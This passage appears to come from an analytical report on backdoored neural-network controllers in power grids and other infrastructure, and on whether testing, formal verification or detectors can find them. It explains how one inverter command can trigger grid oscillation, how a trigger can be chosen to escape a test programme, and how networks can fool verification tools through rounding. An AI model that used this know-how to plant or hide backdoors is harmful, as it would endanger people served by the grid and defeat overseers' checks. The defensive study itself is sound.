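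Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Admittance-Guided Inverter Dispatch Command Manipulation Attack* that a command inside this range can destabilise a small grid. Their hardware-in-the-loop test of five inverters ran the inverters' software on real control processors and simulated the electrical equipment in real time. One command to a 10 kVA inverter, less than 6% of the total capacity, started an oscillation that spread through the whole grid. Within about 1.2 seconds, the frequency was swinging by more than 1 Hz in each direction.

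The danger arises because an inverter and the grid react to each other:

1. A small ripple appears in the grid voltage, as happens all the time.
2. The inverters respond by changing their current. Their admittance, $Y$, gives the size and timing of this response at each frequency.
3. The changed current flows through the grid's impedance, $Z$, and produces a second voltage ripple. With suitable timing, this ripple opposes the original one, and the disturbance dies away.
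4. A new dispatch command changes the voltages and currents at which an inverter operates. This changes $Y$, even though nobody has touched the inverter's software or control settings.
5. At some operating points, the second ripple reinforces the first. Each round then makes the disturbance larger, and the grid starts to oscillate.

For a single frequency, and treating the inverters as one, the original ripple $v_0$ grows or shrinks to

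$$v = \frac{v_0}{1 + L}, \qquad L = Z\,Y.$$

If $L$ is close to $-1$, the denominator is close to zero and a small ripple has a large effect. Engineers test stability by plotting $L$ across all frequencies. If the inverters and the grid are each stable on their own, the combined system is unstable when the curve goes round $-1$.

Zhen and colleagues measured the smallest distance between the curve and that point, and counted this margin as negative if the curve went around the point. The margin was 0.90 in normal operation. The most harmful permitted commands to three of the other inverters reduced it to 0.50, 0.19 and 0.13, but the grid stayed stable. Such commands to the vulnerable inverter reduced it to −0.875, and the grid oscillated 5.42 times per second.

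The earlier example of a planner that sends a wrong target had a linear plant, so changing the target did not affect stability. In a grid, it can. Suppose that $r$ is the commanded power, with a permitted range from −1 to 1, and that a small error $e$ evolves as

$$e(k+1) = (0.7 + 0.4\,|r|)\,e(k).$$

At $r = 0.5$, the error shrinks by 10% per step. At $r = 1$, it grows by 10% per step and is more than ten times as large after 25 steps. The loop is unstable whenever $r$ is above 0.75 or below $-0.75$, yet a check that only compares $r$ with its permitted range would accept these values.

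The researchers changed the command gradually, which showed that the oscillation came from the new operating point rather than the shock of a sudden change. But the harmful command told the inverter to draw its full rated power instead of supplying it, which a battery inverter can do and an ordinary solar inverter without a battery cannot. When comparing the inverters, the researchers also bypassed the protection devices and limiters, so those runs do not show whether protection would have stopped the oscillation or cut off the customers.

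### Why the choice of inverters matters

Larger grids also have weak points, although an attacker can exploit them through only a few combinations of inverters. Zou, Ashebo and Molzahn (2026), in *Targeted Power System Frequency Attack via the Selection of Maliciously Controlled Inverters*, simulated a 179-bus grid with 29 conventional generators and 16 large inverter-based plants. They assumed an attacker controlled three of the 16 plants and wanted to disconnect two particular generators.

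Generators on a grid naturally swing against each other at certain frequencies, and the attacker varies the inverters' power in time with one of these swings to amplify it. In the simulation, the swing repeated about every 1.2 seconds and doubled in size about every 3.5 seconds. The attack continued until one generator's frequency was changing by 2 Hz per second, the level at which the researchers assumed that protection would disconnect it. The target generators swung roughly two to four times as much as the attacking inverters, so the inverters stayed connected.

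The sixteen inverters can form 560 groups of three, and the best group performed far better than any other. Most groups would have disturbed their own inverters more than the two targets. Adding a fourth inverter to the best group made almost no difference, so an attacker would gain more from choosing the right inverters than from controlling many.

The simulation favoured the attacker. The researchers gave the inverters perfect information about the state of the whole grid and assumed that they never reached their power limits. The simulation ended when the first generator reached the disconnection threshold, so it does not show whether a wider blackout would follow.

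The five-inverter oscillation would be easier to reproduce with a backdoor than the larger attack, because a dispatch model could cause it with one fixed command, the simplest kind of target behaviour. To reproduce the larger attack, the model would have to adjust three inverters many times per second in response to the grid's motion, much faster than dispatch normally works.

In both cases, the attacker would also need to know the grid's weak point before planting the backdoor. Zhen and colleagues assumed an intruder who could measure the live network, but a backdoor may lie dormant for months. If the operator adds equipment or changes settings in that time, a command that would once have caused an oscillation may become harmless. A malicious supplier might have an advantage, since building a dispatch model normally requires detailed network data, and the supplier could use updates to keep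 the backdoor current.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies puts a backdoor into a neural controller, connects the controller to realistic infrastructure equipment and follows the result through to physical damage or lost supply. The five-inverter test grid would be a good place to start. Researchers could train one clean and one backdoored dispatch model and show both the same trigger. They would need to keep the protection devices switched on and record which inverters disconnect and how many customers lose power. Repeating the test after changing some of the equipment would show how quickly a planted command becomes outdated.

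A similar test for a water or chemical plant would need to run for hours and include operators who did not know when the trigger would appear, because their response is a large part of the defence in a slow process. On the grid, operators could not act in time, and the result would depend on the order in which equipment disconnects. If protection disconnected the backdoored inverter first, the other four might recover and the attack would cause little disruption. If the healthy inverters disconnected first, one bad command to the smallest class of device on the network could black out the whole network.

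## Is infrastructure different from ordinary software?

A hidden fault might be more serious in a power station than in an office program for seven reasons. Most of them would apply equally to a few lines of malicious code in a conventional controller, so they have more to do with the sector than with neural networks. Some also apply to ordinary software, which can hurt people too.

### Damage that nobody can undo

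No backup will restore a crushed hand or a burned-out transformer, which is the most obvious reason for treating infrastructure as special.

Recovering from an ordinary software failure can also be slow. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

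Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, has contributed to a death. In June 2024, criminals used ransomware to attack Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. King's College Hospital confirmed in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the factors in a patient's death.

But much of the harm from infrastructure failures is reversible. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) states that a disturbance on Britain's grid on 9 August 2019 affected over a million customers. The network companies restored supply within about 45 minutes.

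This reason now rests only on how directly a failure causes harm. A failed blood-testing system harms patients through delays, and staff can use that time to find another laboratory. A bad command to a robot arm or a chemical reactor can injure someone before anybody notices the fault. The reason therefore applies only to the part of infrastructure where machines can hurt people or destroy equipment before protective systems act.

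### Keeping the process running

A company that distrusts a program can often switch it off and examine it, but a grid operator has to match supply to demand every second, and a waterworks cannot close for a week while investigators examine its software.

An operator can often replace the controller without stopping the process. CISA advises operators to make sure that every process with AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to log the AI's inputs and outputs. While the plant runs on its old controller, engineers can feed the recorded inputs to a copy of the network and see whether it repeats the bad command, provided the log is complete.

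Manual control works only if people still know how to run the equipment themselves and have time to take over. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose those skills, and that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

The time available varies greatly, even within one grid. *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), an engineer's report for the regulator on the British system operator's plans, gives the example of an overhead line that carries too much current for continuous use but can safely do so for 20 minutes. That may be long enough for a person to redirect the power.

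A sudden loss of generation leaves only seconds. The grid's frequency, normally 50 Hz in Britain, starts to fall because the remaining generators cannot meet demand. The spinning machines on the grid slow the fall by giving up some of their kinetic energy, an effect called inertia. Ignoring all other responses, the frequency $f$ at first changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{\Delta P\, f_0}{2E},$$

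where $\Delta P$ is the lost power, $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $E$ is the stored energy. The system operator proposed in 2025 to keep $E$ at 102 gigawatt-seconds or more. With that much inertia, a loss of 1 GW makes the frequency fall by about 0.25 Hz per second. Britain starts to disconnect customers automatically at 48.8 Hz, which the frequency would reach in just under 5 seconds.

Five seconds is enough for a battery to respond but not for a person. The previous minimum inertia of 120 gigawatt-seconds would allow 5.8 seconds, but the operator estimated that the lower minimum would save £96 million a year. Bell broadly supports the change because any store of energy can do the same job as inertia if it is large and fast enough. But a grid that relies on fast batteries depends on their control software.

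Infrastructure may also differ from ordinary software in how slowly it is updated. Plant equipment can run for decades, and operators hesitate to update it because an update may interrupt the process. The longer a model stays in service, the more chances a trigger has to occur. If the chance is 1% each year, the trigger has about a 3% chance of occurring over 3 years and about an 18% chance over 20 years. A backdoor may also stay in place longer after someone discovers it.

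Yet infrequent updates can also protect a plant. IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) lists manufacturers' software updates among the ways malicious code could enter an inverter, so an operator who seldom installs them gives an attacker fewer chances to insert such code. Not all infrastructure is slow to change, either. Manufacturers can send new firmware to many rooftop solar inverters over the internet, as they do with household gadgets.

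The relevant lifespan is the model's, which may be much shorter than the machine's. An operator could replace the model in a 30-year-old plant every year. The age of the equipment is therefore a weak reason to treat infrastructure differently from ordinary software, unless the model is as hard to replace as the equipment.

### Failures that spread

Almost every other service needs electricity. In March 2025, a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day. The UK government warns in *NESO’s North Hyde report*, its response to a review of the fire, that a loss of power can disrupt water, transport and telecoms in complex ways.

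The effects can outlast the original fault. In Britain's 2019 power disturbance, some commuter trains shut down when the grid frequency fell and would not restart until a technician arrived. Passengers were still waiting on trains after power had returned to homes.

Failures of ordinary software spread too, as the CrowdStrike outage did from computers to airports and hospitals. But many grid functions can continue for a while without office computers, whereas those computers need electricity, so a long power cut can disable the systems people would use to organise the repair.

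Engineers limit the spread by isolating the fault. Britain disconnects some customers in eight stages as the grid's frequency falls, to keep the power on for the rest. Bell questions whether this still works as intended. Many districts now have solar panels, so disconnecting one removes generation as well as demand and may help the grid less than planned.

Dependence on electricity makes a grid failure more harmful, whether the cause is a backdoor, a fire or a storm. This dependence is a good reason to protect grids, but it isn't specific to backdoors.

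### One model in 10,000 inverters

Suppose 10,000 solar inverters, each running at its full power of 100 kW, together supply 1 GW. If each has a 0.1% chance of being out of action at any moment, and the failures are independent, then on average 10 inverters are out and the grid loses 1 MW. The chance that more than 30 are out at once is less than one in ten million.

If all 10,000 contain the same backdoored model and a shared trigger makes them switch off, the grid loses the whole 1 GW, a thousand times as much. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables many units at once.

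The average can conceal the danger. If the shared trigger is active 0.1% of the time, the average loss is still 1 MW, the same as with independent failures. What changes is the spread around the average. For $N$ inverters of size $c$, each out of action with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the loss is

$$\sigma = c\,\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two inverters. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.3 MW when $\rho = 0$ and 32 MW when $\rho = 1$. A correlation of only 0.01 makes $\sigma$ ten times as large as it is with independent failures.

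Whether a grid could withstand losing 1 GW depends on its reserve, the capacity that responds automatically when the frequency changes. Continental Europe's grid holds at least 3,000 MW, according to *Délibération N°2025-26* (2025) by CRE, the French energy regulator. That figure is based on the largest sudden imbalance the grid's designers expect, such as the loss of the largest generating units (ENTSO-E, *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning*). Losing the 10,000 inverters would use about a third of the reserve, so it should not cause a blackout by itself.

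An event in 2023 supports this. Two French nuclear plants tripped at the same moment and the grid lost 2.66 GW. The frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, according to *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report that the consultancy DNV wrote for the solar industry association SolarPower Europe.

The same 1 GW would have mattered more in Britain, which has a smaller, separate grid. According to Energy-Storage.news' *UK battery storage firms eye post-blackout opportunities*, the minimum reserve there was 1 GW at the time of the 2019 disturbance, so the inverters would have used all of it. That disturbance was a common-cause failure, because one network fault caused two power sources to drop out. Bell notes that every event in the past 20 years that led to automatic disconnection involved linked outages.

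Manufacturers can remotely control far more than 1 GW. SolarPower Europe estimates that in 2023 seven inverter makers could each control more than 10 GW in Europe, assuming each had access to 70% of the inverters it had sold there. Even if the panels were producing only 30% of their maximum, switching off 10 GW of inverters would cut generation by 3 GW, as much as the minimum reserve.

SolarPower Europe also says that a targeted attack on 3 GW could have significant implications for the European grid. It has kept the simulation details confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether "significant" means a blackout or a disturbance that the grid would survive. Exceeding the reserve does not necessarily bring down the grid, because the next defence is to disconnect customers automatically. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) considers imbalances of up to 44 GW.

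A comparison with the frequency reserve covers only lost power. If many inverters suddenly changed their reactive power instead, the voltage could swing and trip other equipment, and the reserve would not prevent this. A few inverters can also start an oscillation without disconnecting.

A common-cause failure needs a shared trigger as well as a shared model. A sticker on a road sign triggers the backdoor only in cars that pass it, whereas a date triggers it across a whole fleet at once. Even then, the failure matters only if the system depends on the units at that moment. For example, a trigger that switched off solar inverters at midnight would have no immediate effect on supply.

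Buying from several suppliers limits the damage one backdoor can do, provided the suppliers do not all license the same model. If four suppliers with unrelated models each provided a quarter of the 10,000 inverters, one backdoor could remove at most 250 MW, although an attacker would also have four suppliers to try. About 80% of the world's inverter manufacturing capacity is now in China. The IEA estimates that choosing a maker from a country the EU does not consider high-risk would add just under 2% to the cost of a large European solar project.

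Random delays could also help. Bell suggests them for a related problem, where thousands of car chargers and heaters switch on together when the electricity price changes. If the inverters switched off at random times over ten minutes, the grid would lose about 100 MW a minute instead of 1 GW at once. The delay would have to be in a separate device, since a backdoored model could override its own delay.

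Makers of ordinary software limit common-cause failures by sending an update to a few customers first. A staged rollout like this would probably have exposed the CrowdStrike fault, because affected computers crashed almost immediately. A dormant backdoor would pass through every stage and reach the whole fleet.

### What a failure-rate target measures

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how reliable they must be. The first column of figures applies to functions that act only in an emergency, such as closing a shutdown valve, and the second to functions that work continuously.

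| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure in any hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers use data on random hardware failures, such as how often a certain type of valve sticks, to show that they meet these targets. A backdoor has no comparable failure rate because it activates when its trigger appears, so a million safe hours are little evidence that the next hour will be safe.

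The targets remain useful for the parts the attacker has not touched. Suppose a controller lets the pressure in a tank rise too high once in ten years, and a separate shutdown valve fails 1 time in 1,000. An accident then happens about once in 10,000 years. If a backdoor raises the pressure too high ten times a year, the valve still fails only 1 time in 1,000, so an accident happens about once in 100 years. That is a hundred times as often as before, but without the valve there would be an accident every time the pressure rose too high.

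A backup controller gives less protection when the same fault can affect both controllers. If two controllers each fail 1 time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both should fail 1 time in a million. Safety engineers know that this is too optimistic, so they correct it with a beta factor, the share of failures that affect both units. With a beta factor of 5%, both fail about 1 time in 20,000. If both contain the same backdoor and receive the same trigger, they fail together every time the trigger appears, and the backup adds no protection against the backdoor.

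Grid operators face a similar problem when they decide how much reserve to hold. In the method that CRE approved, a computer simulates 200 years of the grid's frequency, minute by minute, with random incidents that each have an assigned probability. It starts with a reserve of 3,000 MW and adds 100 MW at a time until the reserve fails no more than once in 20 years. An attack on a chosen day has no historical rate to enter into such a simulation. The attacker could also choose a day when other outages had already used part of the reserve.

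Functional safety does address deliberate faults. IEC 61508 calls for a security analysis when malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. It classes design mistakes and software bugs as systematic failures, which have no meaningful random rate, so engineers must control them through careful development and testing. The limitation therefore concerns the numerical targets, and it applies to ordinary software bugs as well as backdoors. CISA adds that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that current technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing.

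Most office software has no comparable safety requirement, so a plant with a well-designed shutdown system may be better prepared for a hidden fault than a company whose only protection is a backup of its files.

### Reading code and reading weights

The last reason is that a code audit would find explicit malicious rules more easily than a backdoor in a neural network, as Younesi and colleagues remark.

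This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. Younesi and colleagues did not ask auditors to look for either. Their attack also needs ordinary code that multiplies the wheel speeds by the added network's output. An auditor who read that code would have good reason to ask why the robot needed a second network.

The auditor could then test the added network directly. Judging by its layer sizes, it has only about 4,600 weights. It has five inputs: two for the robot's position, one for its heading and two for its destination. On a floor four metres square, steps of 10 centimetres and 10 degrees give about 92 million combinations. A laptop could try them all in minutes and would find the square where the multiplier changes.

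Such a search would not work on a network that takes camera images, because there are far too many possible images. An auditor would also find no suspicious extra component if the attacker had trained the backdoor into the main network. The remark is therefore more convincing for backdoors like these than for the one Younesi and colleagues built.

Conventional code can also be hard to inspect. SolarPower Europe describes how a manufacturer could hide instructions in ordinary inverter firmware and set them to run on a certain date or under certain grid conditions. Finding them could require a full review of the source code. This is often not feasible because the manufacturer would have to reveal its intellectual property, and an outside reviewer would have to repeat the work for every update. Penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, is unlikely to reveal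 the hidden instructions unless the test happens to activate them.

A weakness can go unnoticed even in readable numbers, as the poisoned PID and LQR controllers showed. But the main obstacles to reviewing code are cost and lack of permission, which a regulator or a large customer can reduce. Bell recommends that the British electricity sector take steps to assure the reliability of controller software and the management of its updates. An auditor with complete access to a large neural network's weights, however, may still not know how the network will behave. CISA says it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology.

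### Which reasons survive

The table separates the reasons by origin.

| Reason | Where it comes from | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is physical | The sector | Well, if a command can cause injury or destruction before protection acts |
| The process cannot pause | The sector | Only if no other controller can take over in time |
| Equipment is old | The sector | Weakly, since operators may replace the model sooner |
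| Services depend on one another | The sector, above all electricity | Well, but for every cause of failure |
| Many units share a model | Mass production | Well, if they also share a trigger |
| Safety targets measure random failures | Safety engineering | As a limit on the numbers, not on the whole discipline |
| Nobody can read the weights | The neural network | Well, for large networks in any sector |

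Using a neural network instead of conventional software mainly affects the chance that a backdoor goes unnoticed. The harm a backdoor can do depends mostly on the equipment the software controls and the number of copies. If the 10,000 inverters ran conventional firmware, a shared trigger hidden in it could still take the same 1 GW offline. If the neural network ran in a payroll system, its backdoor would be just as hard to find but could not switch off any inverters.

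Infrastructure is therefore too broad a category for judging the danger. The learned controller at the ENEOS distillation tower runs one slow process, and operators can switch it off and adjust the valves themselves. A backdoor there would affect one plant. A fleet of identical controllers that act within seconds, respond to the same trigger and have no independent backup would be much more dangerous, even if each controlled only the output of one rooftop solar system.

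## Can testing or verification find the backdoor first?

Testing finds a backdoor only if the tests include its trigger, and an attacker chooses a trigger that the tests won't include. Verification covers every input in a range, so it can catch a trigger that the testers haven't thought of, but so far it works only for small controllers with few inputs.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose the trigger is present in a fraction $p$ of the conditions that a tester samples. If the tests are independent, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once in $n$ tests is

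$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-pn}.$$

A tester needs about $3/p$ random tests for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, where $p$ is the fraction of conditions the trigger covers. If the trigger covers one millionth of the conditions, that is about 3 million tests. One million tests would give only a 63% chance.

Three million tests may be feasible in simulation. At 10 seconds each, they would take a single machine 347 days, but 1,000 simulators running in parallel would finish in just over 8 hours. However, an attacker can easily make the trigger rarer. A series of four events, each with a 1 in 100 chance, occurs once in 100 million tries, so the tester would need 300 million tests. A greyscale patch of 3×3 pixels can take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ forms. Networks often respond to near matches too, which improves the tester's chances. Gu and colleagues' sign detector, for example,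 responded to a real Post-it note.

The formula also assumes that the tests sample the conditions the machine will meet in use. An attacker who knows the test programme can choose a condition that it omits, such as a date after the tests end or an untested destination. Then $p$ is zero during testing, so extra tests do not help. After $n$ tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, but only for conditions like those tested.

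A targeted search can find faults that random tests miss. Wang and colleagues searched for small, persistent disturbances that would make a neural controller break its limits while balancing a pole on a cart, and found violations that exhaustive random simulation had missed. But a search can also be aimed in the wrong direction, as Acero's was with the poisoned cruise controllers.

### Proving that the loop stays safe

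Closed-loop verification works with whole sets of states instead of individual tests. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, describe a common form of it:

1. Divide the possible states of the plant into small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate bounds on every command the network could issue there.
3. Apply the model of the plant to the whole cell and all of those commands. The result is every cell the plant could enter next.
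4. Follow these transitions from the starting cells until no new cells appear, and check that none of the cells reached is harmful.

The bounds in step 2 must never be too narrow. They may be too wide, because that can make a safe controller fail the check but cannot make a dangerous one pass.

For example, the error of the unstable scooter described earlier follows $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k)$, with $u$ between −1 and 1. Suppose a network imitates the normal controller, $u = -0.7x$, and the engineer wants to prove that $x$ stays between −1 and 1. For the cell from 0.5 to 1, a tool might calculate that every command lies between −0.75 and −0.3. The next state is then at least $1.2 \times 0.5 - 0.75 = -0.15$ and at most $1.2 \times 1 - 0.3 = 0.9$, which is within the limits. If the next state is also within the limits for every other cell, a scooter that starts within them will never leave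 them.

Now suppose a backdoor makes the network push outwards at full strength whenever $x$ is between 0.700 and 0.701. A random test between −1 and 1 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting the trigger. The verification tool cannot miss it, because the upper bound on the command in that cell must be 1. The next state could then be as high as 2.2, so the proof fails. If the tool splits the cell into smaller pieces, all of them pass except a sliver around 0.7, from which the scooter jumps to about 1.84.

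The tool needed no information about the trigger, not even that there might be one. The main advantage of verification over testing is that a proof covers every backdoor whose trigger lies inside the verified inputs.

The proof rules out harm, but a network that passes can still contain a backdoor. If the requirement were only that $x$ stays between −4 and 4, the same backdoored network would pass, because the scooter is still safe at 1.84 and the network then brings it back.

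Engineers can also prove safety without following the states from cell to cell. The energy-like quantity used to prove stability is known as a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must shrink at every step:

$$V\big(x(k+1)\big) < V\big(x(k)\big) \quad \text{for every state in the region except the target.}$$

With $V = x^2$, the scooter's normal controller cuts $V$ to a quarter of its value at each step. At $x = 0.7$, the backdoor raises $V$ from 0.49 to 3.39, so the condition fails there. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives a complete example, in which the dReal solver confirmed such a condition for a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height.

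A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every harmful one. The engineer proves that no step can take the plant from a state where $B \le 0$ to one where $B > 0$, so the plant can't reach a harmful state from any starting state.

The choice between a barrier certificate and a Lyapunov function affects which backdoors a proof rules out. A barrier certificate against collisions would not rule out the backdoor that stops Younesi and colleagues' robot short of its charger, but a Lyapunov function based on the distance to the charger would, because that distance stops shrinking when the robot stops.

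### What a proof leaves out

Camera images are the hardest input to verify because nobody has a mathematical description of every picture a camera might take. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues studied a system that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. Like earlier researchers, they replaced the camera with a generative network, which generates a runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The earlier researchers had also reduced the images from 200×360 pixels in colour to 8×16 in greyscale.

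The proof covers only images that the generator produces from four numbers, whereas all 128 pixels can vary in a real image of that size. If the generator never produces an image with a sticker on the runway, the proof does not cover a backdoor that a sticker triggers.

An engineer can also leave an input out of the proof by accident. If the controller receives the time, a destination or a history of past readings, the proof has to cover the possible values of these too. A proof for one destination would miss a trigger that depends on a different destination.

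The computer that runs a network can itself trigger a backdoor. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that a tool that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against a malicious network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) designed networks that fool leading verification tools, using backdoors that respond to the computer's numerical precision or order of calculation. A network that the tool has checked can therefore behave differently in use. The 2020 paper recommends accurately modelling rounding in both the verification tool and the deployed network, or using networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic.

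A proof also depends on the model of the plant. If the scooter's errors grow by 35% per step instead of 20%, the highest next state in the example is 1.05 instead of 0.9, and the guarantee no longer holds. To handle such errors, Wang and colleagues set a limit on the difference between the model and the real plant. Their proof holds for every plant within that limit, but a larger limit makes the proof harder to complete.

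Fast controllers are harder to verify than slow ones. A controller that acts more often usually performs better, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that existing methods can then prove safety for a smaller range of states. Each step makes the bounds slightly too wide, and these errors build up. If every step widened the bounds by 1%, ten seconds of control would widen them by about 10% at one command per second, but would make them about seven times as wide at 20 commands per second. The researchers avoid working step by step by treating control as continuous and replacing the network with simple linear pieces, each with a margin for error.

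### How far the tools reach

The problems set in an annual competition give a good idea of what verification tools can attempt. The table lists five from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), but it does not show how much the tools solved.

| Problem | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | What the proof has to cover |
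|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | All states in a region around the target |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within set bounds |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft states |
| Predicted settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Changes around a known pattern of demand |
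| Image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to the pixels of chosen images |

Only the first two rows concern a complete control loop over a whole region of states. The image network is more than 30,000 times as large as the biggest control problem, but its proof covers only altered versions of particular images. The proof would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger is not among those alterations.

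The grid problem is the closest to infrastructure. The task is to check whether a network's predicted settings could break limits on power flow, generation or voltage when demand changes. But the problem does not model how the grid changes over time, so a proof that the settings stay within those limits would not rule out a permitted command that starts an oscillation, like the one in the five-inverter test.

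The number of inputs matters because the number of cells grows exponentially with it. If an engineer divides each input into 100 parts, two inputs give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. Modern tools save work by splitting only the cells that need it. The winning team in 2025 reported that a new method of discarding cells more than halved the time to verify Lyapunov functions.

Research from 2026 has not removed this limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the quadrotor stability problem. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains the controller and its Lyapunov function together to leave less to verify, but leaves systems with more state variables to future work. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026)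 calls such systems an open challenge for the field. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses looser bounds, which are quicker to calculate, during training to produce controllers with a guarantee.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that verifying the large models some robots now use poses severe problems of both scale and specification. The specification problem is that an engineer would have to define correct behaviour precisely for a model that handles open-ended tasks. The paper recommends proving properties of the smaller parts and interfaces around the model instead.

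The tools can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave incorrect answers or failed to support a claimed violation with a valid example. One made 55 such errors, but it relies on sampling and does not promise sound results. The other two made five and two. The winner made none. The organisers also found violations that disappeared when they ran the same network on different hardware.

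A controller with five or six numerical inputs is a reasonable candidate for verification, but a car that steers by camera is one only if the engineer can accept a proof about a simplified model of the camera.

### Looking for the backdoor itself

Researchers have also developed methods that look specifically for backdoors. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) made an early attempt to certify that a network has none, working with networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their method repeatedly draws a random set of images, say five, and tries to prove that no trigger works on all of them. A backdoor that works on 90% of images has a $0.9^5$, or 59%, chance of working on all five. So if the proof succeeds for clearly more than 41% of the sets, such a backdoor is very unlikely to exist.

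For one small network, Pham and Sun needed between 95 and 188 sets of images, depending on the attacker's target digit. The certificate covers only triggers of a chosen size that look the same and sit in the same place on every image. It also doesn't rule out backdoors that work less than 90% of the time. That limit might be acceptable for reading digits, but a backdoor that crashes a car on half its attempts is still very dangerous.

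*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent method for controllers. It treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem. In a simulator, it tries sequences of actions by an opponent or another outside party and concentrates on those that make the controller perform worst. It does not need access to the network's weights.

The researchers tested it on simulated human-like and ant-like robots that race an opponent, where certain moves by the opponent trigger the backdoor. They also tested it on a controller for a mobile phone network, using backdoors that varied in how readily they responded to their triggers. The table shows how often each method found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse is an older method that trains a second network to look for triggers.

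| Backdoored controller | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant-like robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Phone network, responds readily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The first row shows how much a guided search can improve on random testing. If random search succeeds in 3% of attempts of 1,000 episodes each, each episode has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of finding the trigger. By the formula for random tests, a 95% chance of finding it would require about 100,000 episodes. Plan2Cleanse almost always found it within 1,000. It also reported no triggers in clean controllers.

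Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers, and in the hardest case it failed about a quarter of the time. It also needs a simulator that includes whatever the trigger depends on. The search normally looks for a drop in the controller's reward, but the trigger raised the reward of Guo and colleagues' backdoored car. To find that backdoor, the defender would have to search for unsafe behaviour instead, which the method allows.

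Once Plan2Cleanse has found a trigger, it can also limit the damage. When the opponent makes a suspicious move, the program simulates alternative actions and replaces the controller's choice with the best one. This raised the human-like robot's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean robot won 47.0%, so some of the improvement must have come from the extra planning. The ant-like robot won 31.3%, less than the 40.3% it achieved with PolicyCleanse, which retrains the network.

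Each replacement for the racing robots took about 2,000 simulated steps. On the phone network, where 50 steps were enough, a replacement took 26 milliseconds, which would be too slow for a machine that needs a new command every 10 milliseconds. The backdoor also stays in the network, so any trigger the search missed still works.

The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran for several years to develop backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's weights without running it. Trigger inversion works backwards from the network's behaviour to reconstruct a trigger. Inversion was probably more successful in the programme's competitions, especially on larger models, but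 it needs much more computation.

Weight analysis works best on small networks, so it should suit controllers. But it also works best when the defender can learn from a set of similar networks, some clean and some backdoored. The operator of a one-off controller for a chemical plant is unlikely to have such a set. The researchers also found that backdoors are easier to hide in networks much larger than their task requires, such as the shop robot's.

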